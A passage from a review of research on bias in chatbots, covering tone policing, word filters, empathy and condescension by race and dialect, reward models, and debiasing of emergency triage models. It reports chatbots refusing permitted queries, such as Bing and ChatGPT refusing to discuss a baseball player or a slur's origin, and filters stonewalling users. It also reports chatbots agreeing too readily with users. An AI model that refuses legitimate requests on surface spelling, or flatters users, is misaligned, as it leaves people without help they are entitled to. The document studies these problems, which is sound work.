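Sheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison with DialoGPT, an early chatbot trained partly on Reddit discussions. They collected 14,585 Twitter posts with human replies and had DialoGPT reply to the same posts. A classifier marked the replies containing personal attacks. Attacks were more common in replies to posts about Black Lives Matter and MeToo than in replies to posts about veganism, which is also a heated subject. They were rarest in replies to posts about working from home. Human replies followed the same pattern, so the model may have learned it from people.

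That comparison doesn't settle the question about tone, because the researchers did not count tone policing separately from other personal attacks, and posts about racism may have been angrier than posts about veganism. A better test would vary the subject and the tone independently. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) varied only the tone, from very polite to very rude, and found mostly insignificant effects on the accuracy of three models. It did not measure how the models spoke to the user.

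Researchers could write each complaint to a health chatbot in four versions, about either racist treatment or an unfair bill, and either calm or angry. The angry versions would contain the same swearing. Suppose the chatbot objected to the user's tone and ignored the complaint at these invented rates:

| Subject | Calm | Angry | Effect of anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist treatment | 4% | 24% | 20 points |
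| Unfair bill | 3% | 13% | 10 points |

This chatbot polices the tone of both groups, but anger has an effect 10 points larger when the complaint is about racism. That difference is the evidence that the subject of the complaint affects the response. To detect a difference of that size four times out of five, researchers would need about 285 independent conversations for each of the four versions, or 1,140 in all. That is too many to read as closely as discourse analysts do, so close reading and statistical comparison suit different stages of the work.

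The researchers should use the public product, because direct access to the model may bypass the classifiers and conversation limits. They should also script the user's later messages, so that nobody pushes harder in some conversations than in others. Raters would then judge whether each reply objected to the user's tone and whether it addressed the complaint. A language model could help with the first judgement. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) includes instructions for a model that labels replies as, for example, supportive or patronising. Those instructions limit the model to tone, so it would not flag a polite reply that ignored the complaint. The researchers would need to measure differences in empathy separately.

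The test should also vary dialect, because software can mistake African American English for anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion detection on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. SpanEmo, a widely used program, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those with many features of African American English. GPT models also made this error more than twice as often with African American English.

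Only African American speakers of the dialect decided which emotions were present in the tweets with many dialect features. They generally saw more emotion in tweets than other annotators did, so a reluctance to label tweets as angry probably doesn't explain the gap. Dorn and colleagues tested emotion detection, not chatbots' replies. But a chatbot that responds to apparent anger could still lecture a Black user about tone when the user isn't angry.

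### Word filters

A filter can block talk about race without detecting tone. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) explain in *Let's Talk About Race* that a blocklist rejects any text containing a string of letters its developer has forbidden. If a list includes the first four letters of "Pakistan", which form a slur, the filter also rejects the country's name. The creator of one public filter said he was willing to block such words to avoid letting hate speech through.

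Developers can also set a chatbot to warn the user whenever a message matches the list. The warning may look like tone policing to the user, although the program has only compared letters. Schlesinger and colleagues object that deleting words removes conversations in which people discuss or reclaim them, but doesn't remove racism, which people can express without slurs.

Bing and ChatGPT had a similar problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bing Chat and ChatGPT-4 Reject Queries That Mention Kike Hernandez* reports that both refused queries containing certain slurs, even when the user wanted to know a slur's origin or find reviews of a book titled with one. They also refused to discuss a baseball player whose nickname, without its accent, matches a slur against Jews, but answered when the user typed the accents. Accents don't change the user's tone or the question's meaning, so the refusals apparently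 depended on spelling. A chatbot with such a filter could refuse to tell a patient how to complain about a nurse if she quotes the slur the nurse used against her.

Other filters estimate the probability that a text is offensive. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, cite research in which such filters often wrongly flagged African American English, identity terms and the playful insults that some queer people exchange. In their pilot study, volunteers at Google DeepMind talked about identity with a chatbot. If the filter gave a reply a high score, the user saw "I don't know" instead. This happened an average of 4.8 times per conversation, and one participant "felt stonewalled by the responses". When participants could choose to see the hidden replies, they always did.

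The researchers deliberately set the filter to trigger easily, so real products may block far fewer replies. They also didn't ask about participants' race, gender or sexuality, so the pilot can't show whether the filter affected some groups more than others.

### Newer chatbots and their users

Documented cases of tone policing from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Newer chatbots may rarely do it, or researchers may not have looked for it. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers on sensitive subjects such as gun control stayed nearly the same whatever tone the user took. On other subjects, frustrated users tended to get extra reassurance rather than a scolding. But its examples covered public controversies, not users' own experiences of discrimination.

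In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (November 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. None of the accounts they report describes a chatbot objecting to a user's tone. Some participants turned to chatbots because they feared people would "berate" or "mock" them. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area said she would rather ask "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than a person who might be biased.

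Participants who disliked how chatbots talk mostly complained that chatbots agree too readily, and one compared them to a "yes man". Only two gave social bias as a reason for avoiding chatbots. Others worried about privacy, including one who feared leaving a record that the government could use to track transgender people. Transgender participants were much less positive about chatbots than other LGBTQ+ participants (33% versus 73%).

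The lack of complaints about tone policing is only weak evidence that it is rare. Even if everyone who had experienced it would have mentioned it, finding no cases among 60 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The survey asked why people use or avoid chatbots, so some may have experienced tone policing without reporting it. It also focused on sexuality and gender, whereas the Bing study was about racism.

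In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer people at an AI conference worked in groups to look for possible harms in four types of system. Each group had 30 minutes and a written scenario but no real product or transcripts to examine, so the results are informed concerns rather than observations of chatbot behavior. One group worried that a chatbot trained on therapy transcripts would treat queer identity as an illness and agree with users when a therapist should challenge them. Another feared that the workers who label training data would mark discussions of queer health as harmful, which could teach a filter to block those discussions.

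Participants also noted that people who can't find out why a platform removed their posts learn to censor themselves. Appignani and Sanchez attribute a similar effect to Bing, but neither study followed users to see whether it occurs. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot randomly cut off some conversations about discrimination, then checking whether those users soften their wording or drop the subject next time.

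## Empathy and condescension towards different users

A chatbot can be warmer to some users than to others even if it never scolds anyone. When researchers changed only the user's name or stated race, they found small differences in the tone of the replies or none. They found larger differences when they compared replies to messages written by people from different groups, or when they changed the dialect of a message. Most of these studies tested models from 2024 or earlier.

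### Turning tone into a number

The most direct way to measure empathy is to ask people to rate it. In *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), two clinical psychologists used the EPITOME scheme to rate replies to people with mental health problems. EPITOME scores three kinds of empathy from 0 (none) to 2 (strong). Emotional reactions express warmth or concern, interpretations show an understanding of what the person feels, and explorations ask about things the person has not mentioned. Even these two specialists agreed only fairly to moderately (0.25 to 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

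In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to rate ChatGPT's replies to messages in their own variety. Speakers of non-standard varieties found the replies more condescending than speakers of standard English did, but also about 10% more respectful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that people may hear standard English as respectful in itself.

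Researchers also often train a classifier, a small program that learns to copy human ratings, including the raters' preferences. Gabriel and colleagues' three classifiers scored between 80.5 and 92.7 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed and false detections, but only for detecting whether any empathy was present. The study's averages also depend on telling weak from strong empathy, which is harder. Random mistakes make the results less precise, but a classifier that misjudges one style of reply more than another can show a gap in empathy that doesn't exist.

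A second language model can also judge the tone of replies. The judge in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* had to choose one of six labels for each reply: supportive, neutral, patronising, dismissive, moralising or condescending. It agreed with one of the researchers on 92% of replies in one sample of 50, but on only 64% in another sample of 50, for which the team had distorted the recorded questions. The higher figure may partly reflect an easy task, since the tested models answered harmless questions in much the same neutral tone.

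A language model used to check replies for bias may find too much of it if told who received each reply. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) first told GPT-4o which group had received which reply. It labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. To fix this, they hid the groups and had GPT-4o decide which reply would go to which group if the chatbot were stereotyping. Its ratings then tracked the average human rating closely for gender (a correlation of 0.86), less closely for Black–white comparisons (0.67) and poorly for Hispanic–white ones (0.34).

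### Replies to people in distress

Gabriel and colleagues collected 12,513 posts from mental health forums on Reddit, along with other users' replies. Two psychologists assessed a sample of 50 posts, and both rated GPT-4's replies as warmer than the human ones. Their average scores for emotional reactions were 0.86 and 1.11 for GPT-4, compared with 0.23 and 0.50 for people.

The team then asked GPT-4 to guess each poster's race from the text. A researcher checked these guesses for 100 posts and agreed with 94% of them. The main comparison used 253 posts by people GPT-4 took to be Black, 58 by people it took to be Asian, 47 by people it took to be white, and 520 with no indication of the poster's race.

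GPT-4's emotional reactions were significantly weaker for Black than for white posters under three of the five prompts, including one that asked for the style of a clinician. When the prompt asked for the style of a mental health forum, overall empathy was 17% lower for Asian than for white posters, compared with a 12% gap in human replies. The difference between these gaps may be due to chance because there were so few Asian and white posts. The team found no such differences by gender or age.

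These comparisons don't show that GPT-4 responded to race itself, because the posts differed between groups. GPT-4 guessed race from the content, so every post in the Black group contained a clue to the poster's race, such as a hairstyle. The groups may also have described different problems. Human replies to Black posters were less empathetic too, which could mean that people share the prejudice or that the content of the posts drew less sympathy.

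A second experiment separated the effect of race from that of the post's content. The researchers took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and added either a statement, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or a hint, such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4 and paid volunteers replied to every version. The table shows the average score for emotional reactions, with men and women combined.

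| Who replied | How the post signalled race | Black poster | White poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hint | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| People | Statement | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | Hint | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 | Statement | 1.31 | 1.36 |

People were cooler towards Black posters by 0.19 points on average, while GPT-4's gap was 0.02 points. This comparison is the better test of whether race alone changes the tone, although 11 posts are too few to rule out a modest effect. The result suggests that most of the gap in the real posts came from what the posters wrote. That gap could still matter to patients, because if Black users tend to describe distress in ways that draw cooler replies, they get less warmth even from a chatbot whose tone doesn't depend on race.

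### Age, gender and culture

*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 short accounts of emotional experiences, each presented with a description of the user. The researchers created 315 personas by combining eight cultural regions, four genders and six age groups, including combinations that left one or more of these unstated. The personas did not specify race. Each model had to name the user's emotion and write a reply, which the researchers scored with EPITOME.

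Adding a persona usually lowered the intensity of the emotion the models named, and GPT-4o mini's replies became less empathetic for nearly every persona. All four models scored lowest for users from "Confucian" cultures, a group that includes China and Japan. Unlike this one, the other differences broadly matched what psychologists have reported about how groups experience emotions.

Effects found for one trait often shrank when the persona included others. When the persona said only that the user was 55 or older, Llama 3's score for exploring the person's feelings fell by 0.667 points on the two-point scale. The average fall was only 0.003 points across personas that also gave a gender or culture. A study that varies age alone could therefore greatly overstate the drop for older users whose profiles include other traits.

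The study is weak evidence that chatbots treat ordinary users this way, because the researchers asked the models to tailor their replies to the persona, and some of the variation comes from following that instruction. The results on recognising emotions are weaker still, since the models' answers matched the recorded emotion only 12% to 18% of the time.

### Hidden prejudice against a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with a method called matched guise probing. The method adapts an experiment in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers.

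In one study, researchers gave a model a tweet in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. They measured how likely the model was to produce each adjective on a list, then compared those probabilities with the ones for a standard English version of the tweet ("I am so happy…").

The adjectives came from surveys that have recorded Americans' stereotypes since 1933. According to the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, GPT-4 linked the dialect most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When asked about African Americans by name, it chose "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

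In *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, Gupta reports that the adjectives GPT-3.5 chose averaged about 1.3 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive) when the prompt named Black people, and −1.2 when it contained African American English but did not name them. The adjectives that people chose for Black Americans averaged about −1 in 1933 and slightly above 0 in 2012. In a hypothetical murder case, the models chose the death penalty about 28% of the time when the defendant's statement was in African American English and 23% when it was in standard English.

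A general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain the result. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and neither accounted for the stereotypes. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

The adjectives are ranked by how much more likely they became when the dialect changed, so "suspicious" can top the list even if it remains improbable in both versions. The study also measured judgements about a writer rather than replies to one, so it can't show that GPT-4 was rude to people who used the dialect. But a chatbot that associates a patient's dialect with ignorance might explain too much, and one that associates it with aggression might give guarded answers.

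Training on human preferences did not remove the hidden associations. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models with this training, the top adjectives were all positive when the prompt named Black people and all negative when it contained only the dialect.

Newer work finds that the prejudice persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models judge tweets one at a time and in pairs, and the bias was larger in pairs. Telling the model which dialect a tweet was in also increased the bias. By contrast, Hofmann and colleagues found that models were positive when race was explicit. Preference training may have made models careful about the words "Black person" but not about the name of a dialect. Tonneau and colleagues found that advice can also shift with dialect, though not always against Black users.

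### Condescending replies

Fleisig and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. Native speakers then rated a selection of the replies on five-point scales. The table compares the average ratings for the eight non-standard varieties with those for the two standard ones.

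| Quality of the reply | Difference from standard varieties |
|---|---|
| Demeaning | 25% worse |
| Stereotyping | 19% worse |
| Condescending | 15% worse |
| Understanding of the message | 9% worse |
| Naturalness | 8% worse |

These are differences in average ratings, so they don't mean that 25% of replies were demeaning. Speakers of all eight non-standard varieties found the replies more condescending, and the effect was strongest for Jamaican and Singaporean English. African American English was the exception on stereotyping, as replies to it were rated no worse than replies to standard English. Its speakers were also among the least likely to find the replies demeaning. Fleisig and colleagues wonder whether OpenAI worked specifically on this dialect, but they have no evidence that it did.

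Two features of the design make the comparison uncertain. The standard English messages came from Reddit, while most of the others came from private letters, tweets or text messages, so the models were replying to different kinds of messages. Each group also rated only replies to its own variety. If Jamaicans generally give harsher ratings than Americans, that would look like a difference in the replies. The researchers could have corrected for this by having every group also rate the same few replies.

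GPT-4 was tested only with an instruction to imitate the writer's style. Compared with GPT-3.5 under the same instruction, it understood the messages better and seemed warmer, but raters found its replies 18% more stereotyping. These results don't show how GPT-4 would have replied without the instruction.

### How preference training could favour standard English

One possible cause lies in the reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 publicly available reward models on African American Language, another name for the same dialect. The effect could arise in these steps:

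1. Few of the answers that people judge are in African American Language, and some judges may regard the dialect as rude or incorrect.
2. The reward model learns to give an answer in the dialect a lower score than the same answer in standard English.
3. Training then makes the higher-scoring standard English answers more likely.
4. After many rounds, the chatbot rarely uses the dialect, even with people who write in it.

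Mire and colleagues tested the second step. They used software to translate 1,843 questions, and a better and a worse answer to each, into African American Language. All 17 reward models scored the standard English answers higher on average than the translations. When the question was in African American Language, all 17 still scored answers in standard English higher.

The result was less clear for 2,365 pairs written by people, where six reward models significantly favoured standard English and nine favoured African American Language. Part of the first result may therefore come from awkward translations, which speakers of the dialect had rated as only moderately natural. But the human-written test was unusual because it consisted mostly of tweets with no accompanying question.

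The reward models were also worse at recognising the better answer in the dialect, where their average accuracy was 74%, compared with about 78% in standard English. In one example, someone asked for help interpreting blood test results. In standard English, the reward model gave a higher score to an answer that warned of the chatbot's limits and suggested seeing a professional. When both answers were in the dialect, it gave the higher score to the one that enthusiastically offered to read the results. Users may disagree about which answer is more helpful, but the scoring should not depend on the dialect.

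Such errors might also allow condescending answers, because a less accurate reward model would penalise bad answers less reliably. The accuracy test doesn't establish this, because both the questions and the answers were translated, whereas chatbots normally answer in standard English.

Mire and colleagues also did not train a chatbot with these reward models to see whether its manner changed. Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's replies kept only 3% of the distinctive features of African American English in the messages, against 78% for standard American English, which fits Mire and colleagues' account. But they also found that GPT-3.5 kept more features of non-standard varieties with more potential speakers. A shortage of text in some varieties during the first stage of training could produce the same pattern, even if the reward model had no effect.

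### Changing only the user's name

The OpenAI study by Eloundou and colleagues comes closest to measuring what ordinary users experience. ChatGPT can store a user's name and include it in the context of later conversations, as it did in about 15% of chats at the time. The researchers took 1.1 million real requests covering 66 common tasks and generated new replies to them, varying the user's name. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

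GPT-4o compared the replies in pairs. One request concerned projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a woman gets teaching projects and a man gets engineering projects, the pair fits a harmful stereotype, but this can also happen by chance. The researchers therefore calculated

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

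If each reply is equally likely to be about teaching or engineering, whatever the name, a quarter of the pairs will fit the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it, so the net rate is zero.

On a random sample of requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in every model. It exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but in the other five models it stayed below 1% on every task, including medical ones. Rates for race were generally lower, though GPT-4o's judgments of them were less reliable. GPT-4o's ratings of the overall quality of GPT-4o mini's replies, including tone and politeness, did not differ significantly by gender or race.

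A separate search for subtler patterns found that GPT-4o mini used simpler language for women slightly more often than for men. The reply to the woman was the simpler one in 52.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if names made no difference. People might not notice this difference, because their judgements of simplicity matched GPT-4o's only loosely. The search found no significant differences between Black and white names.

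In this study, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer after preference training, the last stage of training, than before it. They declined in all the tasks compared, including medical advice. This is compatible with the findings on dialect, because training can teach a model not to react to a name without changing how it reacts to the way someone writes.

OpenAI's method can't detect that second reaction because every version of a request had the same wording, a limit the paper acknowledges. The result for race is also less reassuring than it looks, since models often fail to infer race from a name. The requests are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on the same data.

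### When adapting to a user becomes stereotyping

Users often want a chatbot to adapt to what they tell it. A frightened person may need comfort before information, and a patient who asks for plain language should get it. But if the chatbot gives a woman a simpler explanation because of her name, it is guessing what she can understand, and she may never learn that a fuller answer was available. ChatGPT made a similar guess when it brought up social pressure in response to a gay man's question about why he could no longer laugh.

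Dialect is a harder case, because users may find a model cold if it always answers in standard English but feel mocked if it imitates their dialect. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which dialect they would prefer in settings such as customer service and text messages. Most wanted either standard English or the option to switch the software to African American English themselves. They were more open to African American English in casual settings, and more willing to let the software detect and match it in text messages than elsewhere.

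In a second part of the study, 228 Black Americans rated text without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They found the models' African American English as authentic as the human examples, and not mocking or offensive, so the objection is not that models write the dialect badly. However, the researchers had given the models samples of real speech or tweets to follow, which a chatbot imitating a stranger would not have.

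Replies got a worse reception when Fleisig and colleagues told models to match the writer's style. One speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing it, and a Singaporean called one reply's exaggerated local English "slightly cringeworthy". Others enjoyed the imitation, including a Nigerian who was glad that ChatGPT was almost "responding like people like me". Since speakers of the same variety can disagree, a chatbot can't tell from dialect alone which style a user would prefer.

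Sandoval and colleagues' survey included no medical settings. Participants preferred standard English in formal settings, and many might therefore want it from a health chatbot too, with an option to change it. The choice of dialect should affect only the style of the answer. A patient who writes "my chest been hurtin since last night" needs the same questions and the same warning about a heart attack as one who writes "my chest has been hurting".

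## Debiasing by prompt and by hiding identity

Three changes to a model's input may make its answers fairer without retraining. The simplest is to add an instruction to be fair, which should help if the model can already distinguish irrelevant details but doesn't ignore them by default. The second is to ask for step-by-step reasoning, so that the model works through the symptoms before answering and stereotypes have less influence. The third is blinding, or removing identity cues from the input.

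These remedies take almost no effort to apply, but their effects vary greatly between models. In one audit, the same fairness instruction reduced gender bias in one model and introduced it in another.

### A test on emergency records

Young and Matthews compared all three remedies in *EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026). Their 9,368 records from a Boston emergency department listed each patient's real age, gender, main complaint, vital signs and medicines. The records had no names, so they added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race. They then made a second version of 9,346 records with the gender and name swapped, for a total of 18,714 vignettes.

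Five models rated each vignette from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) at temperature 0, under four conditions:

- The standard prompt told the model to act as an experienced triage nurse and give a level with a short justification.
- The fairness prompt added that the model must judge only by clinical severity and not let age, gender, race or name influence it.
- The reasoning prompt asked the model to identify the complaint, check the vital signs, estimate what resources the patient would need, and then choose a level.
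- The blinded condition used the standard prompt, but without the line that gave the name, age and gender, and with "they" in place of "he" or "she".

The models returned 374,275 usable ratings. In the table, the first number is the flip rate in per cent. The number in brackets is the net gap in percentage points, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios. A plus sign means the woman's version was more often rated less urgent, and a minus sign means the man's was.

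| Model | Standard | Fairness instruction | Step by step | Blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 (+4.4) | 11.3 (+4.1) | 57.5 (+8.6) | 11.9 (0.0) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7 (+1.7) | 11.7 (+0.6) | 11.6 (0.0) | 0.5 (0.0) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9 (+0.5) | 38.1 (−4.2) | 46.9 (−3.5) | 4.8 (0.0) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7 (−0.5) | 34.3 (+0.8) | 46.9 (+0.9) | 13.5 (−0.5) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8 (−1.8) | 48.9 (−1.0) | 63.9 (−3.4) | 63.5 (−0.3) |

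With the standard prompt, DeepSeek's changes went against the woman 2.15 times as often as against the man, and Gemini's did so 1.34 times as often. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral were near parity, and Nemotron slightly disadvantaged men. DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 changes went against the woman and 10 against the man. Gemini showed no disadvantage for women under 45, but its ratio was 2.13 to 1 among patients 65 and over.

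The researchers call these biases much larger than the one Guerra-Adames and colleagues found in their triage study, but the comparison is between ratios and a difference in percentage points, which are on different scales.

DeepSeek's ratings nevertheless looked fair when judged by calibration. Among patients with the same rating, the hospital had admitted women and men almost equally often. The largest difference at any level was 1.3 percentage points, which tied with Gemini for the smallest in the audit. A hospital that checked only calibration would miss the bias, because a bias of this size barely changes the admission rate at each level. Suppose 30 of every 100 women get level 3 and the hospital admits 43% of them. If bias moves four more women from level 2 to level 3, and the hospital admits half of those four, the admission rate at level 3 rises only to about 44%.

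The blinded results also show how much of each flip rate may be noise. Without the name, age, gender and gendered pronouns, the two versions of a record are the same text, so any remaining flips are random. DeepSeek's rating changed in 11.9% of these identical pairs, almost exactly as often as when the gender differed. The evidence of gender bias in DeepSeek is therefore the uneven direction of its flips, not their rate. Mistral shows no clear sign of bias on either measure. Swapping the gender and name probably caused extra flips in Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano.

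The researchers conclude that all five models respond to gender, because every flip rate exceeded the 5% they had allowed in advance for chance. But they measured chance directly only in Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 ratings when they repeated the same input. The blinded rates aren't a perfect measure of chance under the standard prompt either, since a model may be less consistent when the patient's age is hidden. Even so, Nemotron's 63.5% is extreme for a model at temperature 0.

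### Telling the model to be fair

The fairness instruction worked best in Gemini. Its flip rate stayed the same, but the flips became almost even between men and women. DeepSeek, which had the largest bias, hardly changed.

The flip rate nearly tripled in Mistral and nearly quadrupled in GPT-4.1-Nano. The researchers suggest that the instruction drew the models' attention to the details they were supposed to ignore. This could explain the result for GPT-4.1-Nano, which acquired a gap against men about as large as DeepSeek's gap against women. It explains Mistral's result less well, because the extra flips went both ways, as they would if the longer prompt had made the model less stable. Repeating identical vignettes with the fairness prompt would help separate the two explanations.

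Debiasing prompts are also unreliable outside medicine. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was." The model had to say which person the pronoun referred to. The bias score is how much the model's choice of each occupation depended on whether the pronoun was male or female, averaged over 40 occupations. A score of 0 means that the pronoun's gender made no difference.

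They tried a fairness instruction and several more elaborate methods. In one, the model first worked with neutral placeholders and then saw the original terms. In another, the prompt began with reversed stereotypes, such as the claim that all drummers are women. The table shows the average bias in per cent.

| Model | Plain question | Fairness instruction | Placeholders first | Reversed stereotypes |
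|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 | 25.8 | 5.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 29.0 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 | 27.1 | 16.4 | 15.9 |

The fairness instruction changed the bias by no more than two points and increased it in two of the four models. Placeholders reduced the bias in all four, which suggests that hiding a cue can work better than telling a model to ignore it. Reversed stereotypes reduced the bias in three models but nearly tripled it in Llama 3 70B, which overcorrected towards the opposite stereotypes. One of the starting figures may be wrong, because the published results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral with the plain question are identical on every measure.

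Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt reliably stops a model's built-in biases from carrying over into its answers. They base this on a correlation that measures whether a model associates the same occupations with men before and after prompting. This correlation can stay high while the bias shrinks. With placeholders, it was still 0.95 in Mistral, although the average bias had fallen by about 40%. The conclusion therefore applies to the pattern of bias rather than its amount, which some prompts did reduce.

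The team also asked Llama 3 8B questions about other groups. For sexual orientation, the correlation was 0.47 with a plain question and 0.73 with a method in which the model answers, is told to remove any bias, and answers again. The request to remove bias didn't cause the rise, because the correlation was already 0.75 for the method's first answer. But the request did lower accuracy, from 91% to 80%. For physical appearance, the same method lowered the correlation from 0.81 with a plain question to 0.64. A prompt that helps with one kind of bias may therefore do nothing for LGBTQ patients, or may make the answers they get less accurate.

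*Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) added representative past cases to the prompt when asking the open model Qwen3-32B to predict deaths in intensive care. It reports that this improved both fairness and accuracy, and guided the model more effectively than simple fairness instructions did. The study tested only one model, and past cases can also carry past inequalities in care into the prompt.

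### Blinding and its cost

In Gemini, blinding cut the flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the rate expected by chance. The next table shows how each remedy changed the models' agreement with the hospital's triage ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Standard | Fairness instruction | Step by step | Blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
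| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.44 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.21 |

Blinding barely reduced Gemini's agreement with the nurses but cut Nemotron's by about half. Some of the drop probably comes from hiding the patient's age, which matters in triage because the same symptom can be more dangerous at 80 than at 20. But lower agreement can also be an improvement. If the nurses underrated women's urgency, a model that corrected their mistakes would agree with them less.

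Net gaps close to zero after blinding are expected from any model, because blinding makes the two versions in a gender-swap test identical, and identical texts get the same rating apart from chance. In a hospital, it matters whether real women and men with the same needs get the same rating once the labels are removed. A swap test can't show this, because real women's and men's records also differ in their medicines and wording.

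### Clues that remain

A list of medicines can reveal who the patient is. A contraceptive pill suggests a woman, and a drug that prevents HIV may lead a model to assume that a male patient is gay. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a 2026 study by Zhang in which medicine names and the phrasing of complaints triggered bias in emergency triage even without explicit labels. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research in which race remained detectable in redacted medical notes. Ngo and colleagues found that models can also infer gender from a patient's job and habits. When patients write for themselves, their dialect may be a clue, and removing it means rewriting their words.

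Removing names alone would not have fixed DeepSeek's gender bias. When the researchers changed only the word for the patient's gender, its answers still shifted against the woman 1.57 times as often as against the man. When they replaced the name with another of the same gender and race, the shifts were evenly balanced.

They also removed the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek's changes then had a ratio of 1.25 to 1 against women, and the researchers concluded that age accounts for part of its gender bias. This is doubtful, because both versions of a record give the same age, so age alone can't reveal which patient is the woman. The researchers also compared each blinded record with its original, which included the name and gender, so the remaining gap may come from bias in the original ratings. Age can still help reveal gender when combined with other details. For example, a 68-year-old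 who takes an osteoporosis drug is more likely to be a woman.

A model can also try to do the blinding itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with two models. Each could send a redacted version of the question to a copy of itself that had not seen the conversation, then read the copy's answer before giving its own. The models often left gendered pronouns in the redacted versions and sometimes forgot to include the question. The researchers therefore supplied correctly redacted versions and tested how the models used the copy's answer. Both models usually adopted it, and their answers no longer significantly favoured any group. Because the researchers did the redacting, this does not show that models can reliably blind themselves.

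### When identity is part of the medical problem

Hiding a patient's sex can cause a model to miss a diagnosis. Severe lower abdominal pain in a 30-year-old woman may come from an ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. A model that doesn't know the patient could be pregnant may not consider it. *EQUITRIAGE* can't show how often hiding sex would cause such errors, because it excluded 4,577 pregnancy-related visits from the source data and left 22 more records with sex-linked complaints, such as prostate or ovarian problems, out of the paired comparison.

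Hormone treatment creates a similar problem. Oestrogen can raise the risk of blood clots, so a clinician needs to know whether a patient with a swollen, painful calf takes it. But the drug's name may also suggest that the patient is a woman, including a trans woman. Deleting the name to hide the patient's identity therefore also removes information about the clot risk.

A more careful form of blinding would replace identity labels with the medical facts they stand for, such as "could be pregnant", "has a cervix" or "takes testosterone". A trans man with abdominal pain would get the right questions without the word "transgender" appearing in the prompt, although the model might still infer his identity from the facts. *EQUITRIAGE* did not test this approach.

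### Notes that turn a model against the patient

Hiding a patient's identity also leaves in place what earlier clinicians wrote about them. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how stigmatising language in medical notes affects nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Clinical experts wrote a neutral case for each of four conditions that often attract prejudice: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (which causes widespread pain).

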